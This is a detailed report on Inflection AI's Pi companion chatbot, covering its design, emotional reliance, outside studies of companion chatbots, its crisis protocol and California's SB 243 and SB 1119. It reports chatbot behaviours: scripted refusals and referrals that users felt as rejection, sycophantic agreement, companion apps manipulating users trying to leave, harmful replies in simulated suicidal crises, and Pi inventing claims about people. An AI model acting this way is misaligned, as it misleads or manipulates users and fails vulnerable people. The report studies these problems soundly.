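# Inflection AI's Pi: emotional companionship, reliance and user wellbeing

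## What Pi is and why people confide in it

Pi is a chatbot from Inflection AI, a company in Palo Alto, California. Mustafa Suleyman, Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan founded Inflection in 2022 and released Pi on 2 May 2023. The name is short for "personal intelligence", Inflection's term for an AI that adapts to one person and serves their interests. People talk to Pi about loneliness, grief, family trouble and their mental health. This has raised questions about whether users rely on it too much, whether it keeps them safe in a crisis, and what happens to the things they tell it.

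Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Simonyan had done research there. Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and invests through the venture capital firm Greylock. On launch day, Konrad reported in Forbes that Inflection had about 30 employees and $225 million in funding (*Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*).

The founders made Inflection a public benefit corporation. Directors of an ordinary American company answer chiefly to its shareholders, but those of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the business affects and a public purpose the company has declared. In *An Inflection point*, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) said Inflection's purpose included using AI "to improve human well-being and productivity". The directors' duty is fairly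 loose, because it specifies what they must weigh but not how much each thing should count. In *The AI Friend Zone*, a Greylock podcast episode from the week after the launch, Suleyman called this corporate form experimental and said it would not solve every problem.

### How Pi talks, and how Inflection trained it

Pi's replies are short, informal and warm, and they usually invite the user to say more. *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* (Kahn, 2023) describes a demonstration that Suleyman gave for Fortune magazine. Pi asked what was on Kahn's mind, and Kahn mentioned some pressing deadlines. "Yikes! Deadlines can be so stressful," Pi answered, then asked about them and offered to help Kahn think of ways to finish in time. Suleyman explained that Pi starts with a general supportive line, reflects back what it has heard, and typically asks a question.

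Konrad tried a harder problem, how to tell a boss that you are quitting, which came from a list of anonymised past queries that Inflection supplied. Pi expressed support, then asked why the user wanted to leave and whether they were sure. When Konrad pressed for specifics about notice, Pi suggested checking the contract and the employer's policies. Suleyman believes that ten or twenty exchanges like this bring out what a user really wants to talk about. Pi also kept at least 100 turns of a logged-in user's conversation, so it could later ask, for example, how a dinner party had gone. Kahn pointed out that ChatGPT at the time began every new chat with no memory of earlier ones.

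Pi runs on a large language model, which learns from a vast body of text to predict the next word and can imitate almost any tone. Inflection built its own model and spent the year before launch working on Pi's manner. It hired about 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, to make Pi more sensitive, more accurate and, where appropriate, more lighthearted. Erin Griffith reported this in a New York Times review that the NZ Herald republished.

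On Greylock's podcast, Suleyman described how the training worked. People, or sometimes other versions of the AI, demonstrated good and bad behaviour. The model then received two, three or four candidate replies to the same question, and over tens of thousands of these comparisons, sometimes millions, it learned a general policy for how to answer. Such comparisons can teach a model which answer to a grieving person is kinder, but because they judge individual replies, they don't measure whether a year of kind answers leaves that person better off.

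Suleyman told Kahn that the short replies were also one way of keeping Pi within its guardrails, the rules and mechanisms that limit what a chatbot will say. A language model builds each sentence on the ones before it, so a long answer has more room to drift into something strange or harmful. Short replies don't limit the length of the conversation, though, which can continue for as long as the user keeps answering Pi's questions.

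Inflection also restricted Pi at launch from writing code, essays or marketing plans, and Suleyman hoped that these limits made it "a little bit more safe". In Gizmodo's *This 'Companion' AI Chatbot Convinced Me to Find a Therapist*, he also said that leaving those tasks out freed much of the model for general knowledge and conversational style, and that this was how Inflection got Pi to sound so empathetic. Inflection trained Pi to stay even-handed about personal decisions and to be more cautious when the stakes were higher. Inflection said that Pi would direct users who seemed to be in danger to professional help.

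### A companion, with romance ruled out

The founders offered Pi as "a coach, confidante, creative partner or sounding board". The launch announcement, which MarTech Series' *Inflection AI Introduces Pi, Your Personal AI* reprinted, also called it a "kind and supportive companion", a word that Hoffman would later set apart from "friend". Pi is in any case a companion chatbot in the ordinary sense: its makers intend it for a continuing, personal relationship with the user and not mainly for tasks. (California law has its own, narrower definition.)

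Emotional reliance means regularly turning to a chatbot for comfort or company, which may help or harm the user. It becomes emotional dependence when the user finds it hard to reduce, when it displaces other people, or when it causes distress if the chatbot is unavailable. One reviewer of Inflection AI's Pi in Apple's App Store works night shifts and talks to Pi during panic attacks because few people they know are awake. This is an example of reliance, but it would be turning into dependence if the reviewer stopped calling friends who were awake.

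The best-known companion chatbots of 2023 worked differently from Pi. Replika offered each user a personal companion and had become known for sexually explicit chats. Konrad contrasted Pi with Replika, some of whose users had reported unhealthy attachments. Character.AI lets people talk and role-play with many invented characters. Pi has one character, which Inflection tried to keep consistent for every user, and romance is off limits. When a conversation turns romantic, Suleyman said, "you get friend zoned pretty quickly". He also wanted Pi never to pretend to be human.

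These rules remove one cause of attachment, but a person can still become attached in a more ordinary way, by getting used to being listened to. Inflection was not trying to prevent this. On the same podcast, Suleyman described Pi as a lasting relationship that he expected to become "ever-present".

### Why people confide in it

Suleyman explained the demand by saying that many people lack easy access to someone who pays attention, asks questions and gives a little encouragement. Users' accounts fit this, and also suggest that people can be reluctant to ask friends or family for that attention. Griffith spent a weekend chatting with Pi and on Monday morning told it that there was too much work for one day. Pi had Griffith list the remaining tasks so that they could rank them together. Griffith wrote that the advice was obvious but worked. A friend or relative could have listened instead,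 but they were busy and had heard it all before. The night-shift worker who reviewed Pi in the App Store likewise worried about burdening friends with talk of anxiety, but didn't worry about this with Pi.

Shame can be as strong a reason to confide in Pi as convenience. Another App Store reviewer had heard voices for three years and hidden it from everyone except their mother and sister. After a day of telling Pi about it, the reviewer had a doctor's appointment and planned to tell the doctor everything. App Store reviews come from people who chose to write them, so they can't show how often confiding in Pi goes well. A third reviewer, once fond of Pi, deleted it after it forgot their name, mixed up personal details and kept contradicting itself.

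The night-shift worker also felt sure, "without a doubt", that Pi would keep a confidence. Suleyman had encouraged that feeling by promising "a private place to think". But Gizmodo's reviewer, a technology journalist whose grandfather had died the day before, hesitated to discuss the death because the words would end up on Inflection's servers. When the conversation moved on to childhood stress, the reviewer told Pi about one past event, despite knowing that it could not care or judge, and regretted it at once. Pi asked whether the reviewer had ever seen a therapist and named two websites for finding one.

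Reviews of Pi's conversation were mixed. Konrad found that it could come across as "relentlessly bland", but added that this was probably for the best in a chatbot that people might consult about leaving a job. Griffith tried to pick fights with Pi, which responded kindly, and found its constant balance tiring. Maginative's *Inflection Unveils Pi, a Revolutionary Personal AI* was more positive, praising a manner so engaging that "you almost want to build a relationship with it". Pi also made things up. It attributed opinions to Griffith that Griffith had never expressed, and it told two Forbes reporters that Konrad was also John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos.

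In Griffith's review, two psychologists raised more basic objections. Sherry Turkle of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said that "the performance of empathy is not empathy" and that companionship is one of the few areas where people need people. Adam Miner of Stanford University worried that easy conversation hides how unequal the two sides are, since a chatbot can draw on the whole internet and remember forever what a person says. He also noted that a chatbot, unlike a licensed psychologist, does not answer to a professional board.

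Turkle's objection would apply even if Pi never made a mistake, and its strength depends largely on what Pi replaces. At four in the morning, when nobody else is awake, Pi may not be replacing anything. Griffith's case is less clear, because there were people to call.

### What changed for users after 2023

Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* reported that by March 2024 Pi had one million daily and six million monthly users, and that conversations averaged 33 minutes. ChatGPT was far larger, with 100 million weekly users by November 2023, as Axios' *Inflection AI's friendly chatbot tops 1 million daily users* (2024) noted.

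Twelve days after Axios published those figures, the company lost most of the people who had built Pi. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) announced on 19 March that Suleyman and Simonyan were leaving to start a consumer AI division at Microsoft. Hoffman stayed on the board, and Sean White became chief executive. About 70 employees also went to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Inflection AI reveals new team and plan to embed emotional AI*. The news report *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* put Microsoft's payment to Inflection at $650 million. Inflection would now concentrate on building AI models for businesses, but it promised "no immediate changes" to Pi.

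The changes began in May, when Inflection withdrew Pi from WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger without publishing a blog post about it. Neowin's *Inflection AI drops support for Pi AI on messaging apps* reports that its writer found out by messaging Pi on WhatsApp and receiving a notice that directed users to the website and mobile apps. In August, Inflection capped free use. White said in Axios' *Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot* (2024) that the cap would affect people who sent many messages a minute for hours at a time. Until shortly before, the company had been considering phasing out the consumer version entirely. From then on, users could export their conversation history to keep or to use with another chatbot.

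Inflection's public benefit form did not guarantee that Pi would survive, but White said in a March 2025 interview with Tech Brew, *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, that the company kept Pi going partly to carry out its public benefit duty. He also gave commercial reasons: Pi demonstrated the conversational skill that Inflection was selling to businesses, and the company learned from it how people use such systems.

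Inflection turned back to consumers on 21 July 2026, when it announced an updated Pi with better voice, conversation and memory, and new tools for reminders, to-do lists and shopping (Inflection AI, 2026). The new tools bring Pi closer to the personal assistant, or "chief of staff", that Suleyman had planned as a second phase in 2023. The company also opened Inflection AI Labs, an arm for public experiments and research, whose first product is Pi Journeys.

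Pi Journeys is an experimental companion app organized around the user's stage of life. Inflection AI's *Journeys AI* lists versions for young adults, new parents, caregivers, people in mid-life, elders and households, along with a private journal. The app helps caregivers keep track of appointments and medicines, and reminds people in mid-life about those they have "gone quiet on". It drafts messages but sends none without the user's approval. It keeps notes only on people the user mentions, and the user can read and edit those notes.

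The aim is to bring users closer to the people they already know, which would partly answer Turkle's objection if it worked. The July announcement supported the idea with a survey of what people want from AI, including emotional understanding, but this can't show whether users of Journeys see more of their friends.

Inflection AI's *Terms of Service* bar anyone under 18 from using Pi, although a 2024 version of the App Store listing carried a 17+ rating. The company last revised its privacy policy, which covers its mobile app, on 11 August 2026.

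## Does Pi lead people to rely on it emotionally?

Reid Hoffman responds to this worry by saying that Pi never claims to be anyone's friend. On his podcast Possible in May 2025, he argued that an AI that poses as a friend harms its user. He praised Pi for calling itself a companion and encouraging people to keep up their human relationships. Business Today's *'AI not your friend'* (2025) reported the remarks, which came as Meta was adding AI companions to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

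### Hoffman's argument

The argument comes down to four claims:

1. Friendship runs both ways. A friend is there for you, and you are there for the friend.
2. No AI today can reciprocate like this.
3. An AI that pretends to be a friend therefore harms the user, because it changes how the user understands real relationships.
4. A companion doesn't have to reciprocate, and a good one helps people go back out to their friends.

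Hoffman had already expressed this view of friendship in a 2023 interview, On Being's *AI, and What It Means to Be (More) Human*, where he described friends as people who agree to help each other become better versions of themselves. Pi doesn't meet that standard, since it has no life of its own that a user could improve.

In *Transcript for interview with Reid Hoffman* (Bi, 2025), Hoffman says a dog isn't a friend either, because owners have dogs spayed without their consent, which nobody would do to a friend. The relationship can still be wonderful. But this comparison weakens the argument. People grieve for their dogs and plan holidays around them without settling whether "friend" is the right word, so it's hard to see why the word "companion" should keep anyone from becoming attached to Pi.

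Hoffman doesn't really deny this. Bi read him a passage from *Superagency*, Hoffman's book, which says it "seems inevitable" that people will form deep and lasting bonds with AIs as expressive as we are. Hoffman replied that such bonds are no cause for alarm in themselves, and that the danger is "unsophisticated" relationships, in which people treat an AI as they would a human. So he accepts that people will bond with Pi, and his position depends on Pi's behaviour keeping the bond healthy.

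Liedtke (2025), in *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*, asked Hoffman whether some people would embrace an AI as a bosom buddy and become more isolated. "Some of that will happen for sure," Hoffman said, as it had with television and the internet. He then gave the example he always gives of Pi's behaviour: if a user tells Pi "you're my best friend", Pi answers that it is their AI companion and asks whether they have seen any of their friends recently. In Inflection AI's announcement of July 2026, he said more broadly that humans should be "amplified by AI, not replaced", and that this was the principle behind Pi. The same announcement promised "the same Pi people have come to rely on". The two statements are compatible, since someone can rely on Pi to rehearse a difficult conversation and then go and have it.

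Still, this is a co-founder's account of one reply to one sentence. Someone who is becoming dependent on Pi may never call it a best friend, but may talk to it every night and get replies that Fortune (2023) described as validating and supportive at every turn. Inflection could count how often Pi steers such a person towards other people, but neither its March 2024 usage figures nor its July 2026 announcement includes that number.

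Cheong, Chen and colleagues, in *Emotional Reliance on AI*, also give a reason to question the claim that a companion needn't reciprocate. They think the one-sidedness causes the harm. Friends get tired or hurt and eventually push back, and people learn empathy and responsibility by noticing this. A chatbot is endlessly patient and its user owes it nothing, so someone who gets used to confiding in one may lose some tolerance for the awkwardness of real people. If that's right, the harm would occur whatever Pi called itself. But Cheong and colleagues drew on a workshop with thirteen researchers and didn't measure whether anyone's tolerance had declined. Hoffman has a milder version of this worry. He told Bi that people who bark "no, stop" at Amazon's Alexa shouldn't start talking to each other that way.

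Hoffman co-founded Inflection, so he has an interest in condemning what Meta is selling and approving of Pi. But he also said that the industry should standardise around this distinction and that governments should step in if it doesn't. Inflection would have to change little under such a rule if Pi already behaves as he says.

### How long people talk to Pi

When Pi launched, Hoffman said on Greylock's podcast that pushing people to spend as much time as possible with it could conflict with helping them, and that five minutes of use "is great" if those minutes are good ones. Suleyman said Inflection was trying to do the opposite of maximising engagement and wanted to make money in a way that gave it no reason to keep people on the platform.

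Ten months later, Inflection AI presented engagement as good news. Besides the 33-minute average, it reported that one in ten conversations lasted more than an hour and that about 60% of the people who talked to Pi in a given week came back the next. It also said that Pi had higher monthly "stickiness", a measure of how regularly users return, than leading competitors. Suleyman told Axios that Pi's user base had been growing by about 10% a week for two months.

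We can't tell from these numbers whether Pi was good for anyone, because people return both to things that help them and to things they can't put down. Some of the long conversations may not have been about comfort, since Inflection said people used Pi to study for biology exams and draft business plans. With one million daily users and six million monthly users, the average monthly user opened Pi on about five days a month. That doesn't sound like dependence, but the average can hide a more worrying minority who talk to Pi for an hour every night. Inflection published nothing on whether users felt less lonely or saw more of their friends.

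Inflection meant to avoid an engagement model, but it chose engagement figures as its evidence of success. Hoffman's remark about five minutes doesn't quite imply that those figures are bad, since he said only that short use was fine.

### What Pi users told researchers

Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people who used chatbots to work on their mental health. Most used Pi, several used ChatGPT, and a few used others such as Kindroid, a companion app, and Microsoft's Copilot. The interviews ran from 10 January to 16 March 2024, ending three days before Inflection announced Suleyman's departure. Participants were aged 17 to 60 and lived in eight countries. Each had had at least three conversations of 20 minutes or more with a chatbot about their wellbeing, and most used one at least several times a week.

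Most participants said the chatbots had improved their lives. They described better relationships, better moods, and recovery from trauma and loss, and most found the chatbots patient, kind and non-judgemental. One participant, whom the researchers call AirGee, had gone through a series of losses and said, "Without this, I would not have survived this way." Another, Barry, came to understand his husband's behaviour better and could respond more helpfully. The effect on Richard was negligible because the chatbot didn't help when his feelings were most intense.

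The interviews support Hoffman's view on whether chatbots replace people. A few participants saw advantages over human company, such as feeling safer or being able to talk about any topic. More said that the chatbot had helped them connect with other people, although Siddals and colleagues don't give exact counts. JeeP, who was 60, became less inhibited about opening up, started seeing a human therapist, and used Pi to prepare for sessions. AirGee said that Pi recommended talking to a therapist when things got too dark, so at least one account of Pi redirecting a user comes from outside Inflection.

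Pi could also steer people away from others. It suggested that Oranoid, who was 17, break completely with a group of friends who had been mean, and Oranoid felt freer and more confident afterwards. The advice may well have been good, but Pi had only Oranoid's account of what had happened.

That raises the problem of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter people when it shouldn't. Sandro, 48, noticed that the chatbot "will never challenge you" and would always take his side. But Linda's Kindroid pointed out that she had become quite cynical, and after some thought she agreed. A chatbot that always takes your side could make a quarrel with a friend worse while feeling like excellent support, and a user's satisfaction wouldn't reveal the harm.

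The chatbots' guardrails caused the most distress. Most participants had run into scripted warnings or referrals to professionals, which some found awkward and others felt as rejection. Li, who was 18, compared it to losing "your last chance to talk to people". Anna told a chatbot about being depressed, and it kept recommending a professional even after Anna explained that the local crisis line hadn't helped. A.D. began to leave things out after a chatbot flagged a message. Siddals and colleagues write that these rejections were the closest anyone came to describing harm, and they suggest that scripted referrals may fail people when they most need a response. Nineteen interviews can't show how many other people such referrals have helped, but they do suggest that a guardrail hurts most when the user feels there is nobody else to turn to.

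This sample also cannot show how often Pi helps people. Siddals and colleagues advertised on forums, including one for Pi users. Of the 35 people who signed the consent form, the 19 who booked an interview took part. Most were well educated, comfortable with technology and dealing with milder conditions. People who were disappointed by Pi or embarrassed by how much they used it had less reason to volunteer. Siddals, who disclosed good personal experiences with such chatbots, conducted all the interviews and developed the themes largely alone.

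### Trials and surveys of other chatbots

The larger studies looked at ChatGPT and Character.AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized controlled trial by a team from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The team asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and the final analysis included 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked, so that differences in outcome could be attributed to these conditions. The personal topics, such as what the participant was most grateful for, were meant to resemble conversations with a companion chatbot.

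On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. The regression coefficient was 0.10 for dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so long conversations may have made people lonelier, or people whose month was going badly may have talked for longer.

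The study gives some indirect support to Hoffman's claim about pretended friendship. Participants who saw ChatGPT as a friend socialised less and were more dependent at the end. Again, it is unclear which came first, and ChatGPT is a general assistant that nobody had marketed to them as a friend. People can evidently form that impression without any pretence, which casts doubt on the idea that an honest label protects them. But participants who felt that ChatGPT recognised and cared about their negative emotions socialised more, so feeling understood by a chatbot doesn't always go with withdrawal.

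People in the personal conversation group were slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who chose their own topics. Both differences faded among people who talked for longer.

Participants did change their minds about whom to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared whom the same 981 people wanted to talk to about personal issues before and after the month. They could choose AI, a human, both or neither.

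| Topics discussed with ChatGPT | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Participant's choice | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, it's reasonable to conclude that personal conversation caused the larger shift. Emotional reliance seems to have grown without much dependence, since people became more willing to take their troubles to an AI but most still wanted humans as well.

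Shi and colleagues also ran a new survey followed by two experiments, with 1,951 people in total. In the experiments, people recalled a significant emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. They were then randomly assigned to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. A second AI, which graded the conversations, rated the first AI's replies to them as no more empathetic than its replies to people who had chosen a human. Even people who hadn't chosen the AI became more willing to use it. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. These are stated preferences, and nobody checked whom people actually turned to later.

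Much of this plausibly applies to Pi. In the 28-day trial, the people ChatGPT validated most often were the most likely to prefer AI at the end, and expressions of empathy and personal questions were associated with the same shift. Pi routinely does these things. The finding about choice is also relevant because Pi's users chose it, so their warm accounts partly reflect the kind of people who wanted an AI listener in the first place.

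The amount of use is harder to compare. Participants in the trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes, which is less than the length of the average Pi conversation in March 2024. Inflection didn't explain how it timed conversations, and its users didn't talk to Pi every day. But if long use does cause harm, the trial had few people whose use was long enough to show how it would affect Pi's users.

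In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, an OpenAI-led team (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to analyse more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy use was associated with signs of dependence. Even among the heaviest users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. The share of emotional conversations is probably larger for a companion chatbot like Pi.

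Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a different kind of companion product from Pi. Of these, 237 donated their chats. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Overall, more intensive use went with higher wellbeing, so time spent isn't by itself a good measure of harm.

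People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and a survey at one point in time can't separate the chatbot's effects from the situation that led someone to it. Romantic role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, but that finding shouldn't apply to Pi, which refuses romance. Emotional and social support, which is much of what Pi offers, appeared in 80% of them.

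### The case against companions

The American consumer group Public Citizen thinks AI companions in general are unsafe as a substitute for human relationships. Its *Counterfeit Companionship* argues that loneliness is the brain's signal to seek out other people, so a product that soothes the feeling can weaken the urge to act on it. Someone could feel better while becoming more isolated. Companies have little reason to prevent this, because they profit from more users, longer sessions and more intimate disclosures. Public Citizen also cites a Harvard Business School study of six companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. The apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time when users tried to say goodbye.

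The argument about loneliness is good, partly because it explains how users can be sincerely grateful for something that is bad for them. It also fits the trial's average result, in which loneliness and socialising both fell, though that result had no comparison group. Public Citizen goes too far when it cites the link between heavy use and loneliness as a sign that chatbots make people lonelier. It acknowledges that companions can help some people in some circumstances, citing evidence that they temporarily relieve loneliness.

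The commercial argument fits Pi less well. Inflection advertised Pi's long conversations in March 2024, but five months later it capped free use for people who sent messages for hours at a time. A company that made its money from their attention would have been slow to do that.

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage users to contact other people as well when it detects an emotional conversation. Hoffman says Pi does this. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers to measure such encouragement in ChatGPT. In text conversations, about 23% of the replies to an average participant conveyed the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested a social activity. The voice versions did both less often. Yet with equal time spent, the text users ended the month lonelier and more dependent than the voice users, possibly because their conversations were more emotional.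 Even if Pi often encourages users to contact other people, that would not show whether they take the advice.

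## Can Pi be supportive and safe in a crisis?

Suggesting that a user call a friend may be enough when the user is lonely, but not when they are thinking about suicide. According to the NZ Herald, Suleyman told Griffith in 2023 that Inflection had designed Pi to refer users to professionals if they expressed a wish to harm themselves or others. He also said that Pi shouldn't pretend to be human and must "know what it does not know".

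### Support and therapy

Emotional support is the attention, sympathy and encouragement a good friend gives. Therapy is treatment in which a therapist works out what is wrong, follows a method, and challenges the client when agreeing would do harm. Inflection presents Pi as a companion, but conversations with it can come close to therapy. When Griffith felt overwhelmed, Pi suggested "making space" for negative feelings, practising gratitude, and doing breathing and muscle-relaxation exercises. Griffith recognised the language of cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on a person's habits of thought. Users also bring clinical problems to Pi, as did the App Store reviewer who had heard voices for three years.

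In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could do a therapist's job. They drew 17 features of good care from ten clinical guidelines and manuals. They then wrote ten messages like those a client with suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania or obsessive-compulsive symptoms might send. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while five commercial chatbots, including Pi, did so only about half the time.

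Pi did comparatively well in the two cases where Moore and colleagues discuss individual chatbots. It responded appropriately to a message that hinted at suicidal thoughts, as two of the others did, and it isn't among the three they fault for failing to correct a user's delusion. But each chatbot received only ten messages, so these results are weak evidence of how Pi would do across hundreds of real conversations. Inflection could also point out that Pi doesn't claim to be a therapist, while some of the others had "therapist" in their names, but a person in crisis may not care how the product is labeled.

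Moore and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, which better answers wouldn't resolve. They argue that the success of therapy depends on the alliance between therapist and client, a relationship between people in which the therapist has an identity and a stake, and cares what happens to the client. In their view, a language model can't form this alliance because it has none of these qualities.

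A chatbot may still do some good, because some of the benefit of therapy may come from its techniques. Moore and colleagues cite a trial in which people who used a specially trained chatbot, Therabot, improved more than people on a waiting list. But the trial excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, and clinicians reviewed all of Therabot's messages, so it provides little evidence that a chatbot would be safe in a crisis.

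Inflection can accept most of this argument. It forbids Pi to pretend to be human, which already concedes that Pi lacks a human identity. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots could provide social support outside clinical settings. But a supportive conversation can become a clinical one within a single message. A therapist can then have a client in imminent danger admitted to hospital, whereas Pi can only urge the user to get help.

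### Inflection's crisis protocol

Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025, last updated 22 December) describes how Pi should respond in a crisis. If the system detects suicidal thoughts, self-harm or other suicide-related content, Pi should immediately acknowledge the user's distress and encourage them to seek support. It should then direct them to local crisis services through a helpline finder from Throughline, an outside provider.

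Pi will also interrupt conversations that could encourage suicide or self-harm. In some cases it may pause the chat so that the user takes a break.

Inflection also takes measures that apply before any crisis. Pi tells users that it is an AI in their first chat, and again if they ask. Inflection states in app stores and on its platform that Pi is suitable only for people aged 18 or over. It gives the model safety principles and examples of good responses to a crisis, and it runs its own tests for behaviour that could inadvertently encourage suicide or self-harm. It regularly assesses the quality of Pi's responses and looks for recurring problems in user feedback.

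These steps are sensible, but the protocol contains no evidence of how well they work. Inflection gives no test results and no estimate of how often Pi misses a person in danger or reacts to a harmless remark. It also does not say how long a pause lasts. On Inflection AI's App Store page, the reviewer who deleted Pi complained that it had sometimes "stepped away", and asked how an AI could do that. The same reviewer's account was suspended after they told Pi a story they considered inoffensive. The reviewer does not mention a crisis, and a technical fault could explain the absences, but the review shows how confusing an unexplained pause can be.

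The age rule is also weaker than it looks, because the protocol describes no way to check anyone's age. Many competitors had looser store ratings than Pi's 17+. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, cites a count by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, which found that 60% of 4,346 companion apps had store ratings that allowed minors. Developers declare these ratings themselves.

The protocol doesn't address emotional dependence. Someone who talks to Pi for hours every night and has stopped seeing friends wouldn't trigger any of these steps unless they also mentioned suicide or self-harm.

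### What California requires

Inflection wrote the protocol to comply with SB 243, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), added sections 22601 to 22606 to the state's Business and Professions Code. As passed, it defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants.

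Under section 22602, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

Inflection's protocol meets these requirements on paper. It goes further than the law by telling every new user that Pi is an AI, which the law requires only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. The law also requires operators to warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, and Inflection's 18-and-over statement more than covers this. The protocol is less complete on measurement, because Section 22603 requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" and Inflection doesn't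 name its method.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols, and the reports can't include personal information about users. The office will publish the data, so the public should learn how often Pi refers people to crisis services. The figure will be hard to interpret, because a high count could mean that many users are in distress or that Pi often reacts to harmless remarks. It also won't show how many people contacted the services Pi referred them to.

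Under the law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, reasonable legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

California added stronger rules for children on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that the new law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Raine's parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death but supported the law.

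The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) places most of the new duties on companies that admit children. A company that bars children, as Inflection does, must still determine its users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. From July 2027, it must also publish a description of how it complies.

Under those protections, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or suggesting that the child needs to return often. Neither this law nor SB 243 gives lonely adults the same protection.

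### The Northeastern result and White's explanation

Inflection's best evidence on crisis safety is an outside study from Northeastern University. *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* (Schoene and Canca, 2025) found that Pi was the only one of six systems that gave nothing but contacts and resources for getting help in both test cases. One of two versions of ChatGPT-4o also withheld harmful information in both cases. Two cases are too few to show how reliably either chatbot would do so.

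In *AI Safety*, Sean White, Inflection's chief executive, attributes the result to four design choices. The first is to treat every message as part of a longer conversation. If a user admits to suicidal thoughts and later asks a question that would otherwise seem innocent, Pi should connect the two and direct the user to help. The second is "intent-based routing". When a conversation turns to a sensitive subject, the system switches to different safeguards from those it uses for recipes or homework.

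White's third choice is to keep reminding users that AI is a machine. The fourth is to avoid confusing "being agreeable" with "being safe", which guards against sycophancy. Chatbots become sycophantic when developers train them on human feedback, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators. The committee cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. In a crisis, a sycophantic chatbot could agree with a user who says that things are hopeless.

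White doesn't claim to have solved the problem, and all four choices are reasonable. But he reports no comparison of Pi with and without any of them, so it's unclear which ones made the difference. The first two seem the most likely to have helped, since they affect whether the system detects danger. Reminding people that Pi is a machine is honest, but it's hard to see how that would stop a model from giving harmful information.

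Other chatbots have since become better at handling suicide and self-harm. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a follow-up in which Schoene and Canca tested eight popular chatbots on 16 conditions. Most handled those two subjects adequately but did much worse on others, such as eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek failed 81% of the time on sensitive mental health questions. The article doesn't mention Pi, but Inflection's protocol has a similar gap because it covers only suicide and self-harm, although White's routing may catch other sensitive subjects.

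A single good answer is also weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave in a long conversation, which is how people use Pi. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, ran 960 conversations in which an AI model played a person in a suicidal crisis for 20 turns. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, compared with 5.0 for general-purpose chatbots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with 2.1 and 1.4, but Grok 4.3, also a general-purpose chatbot, averaged 12.0.

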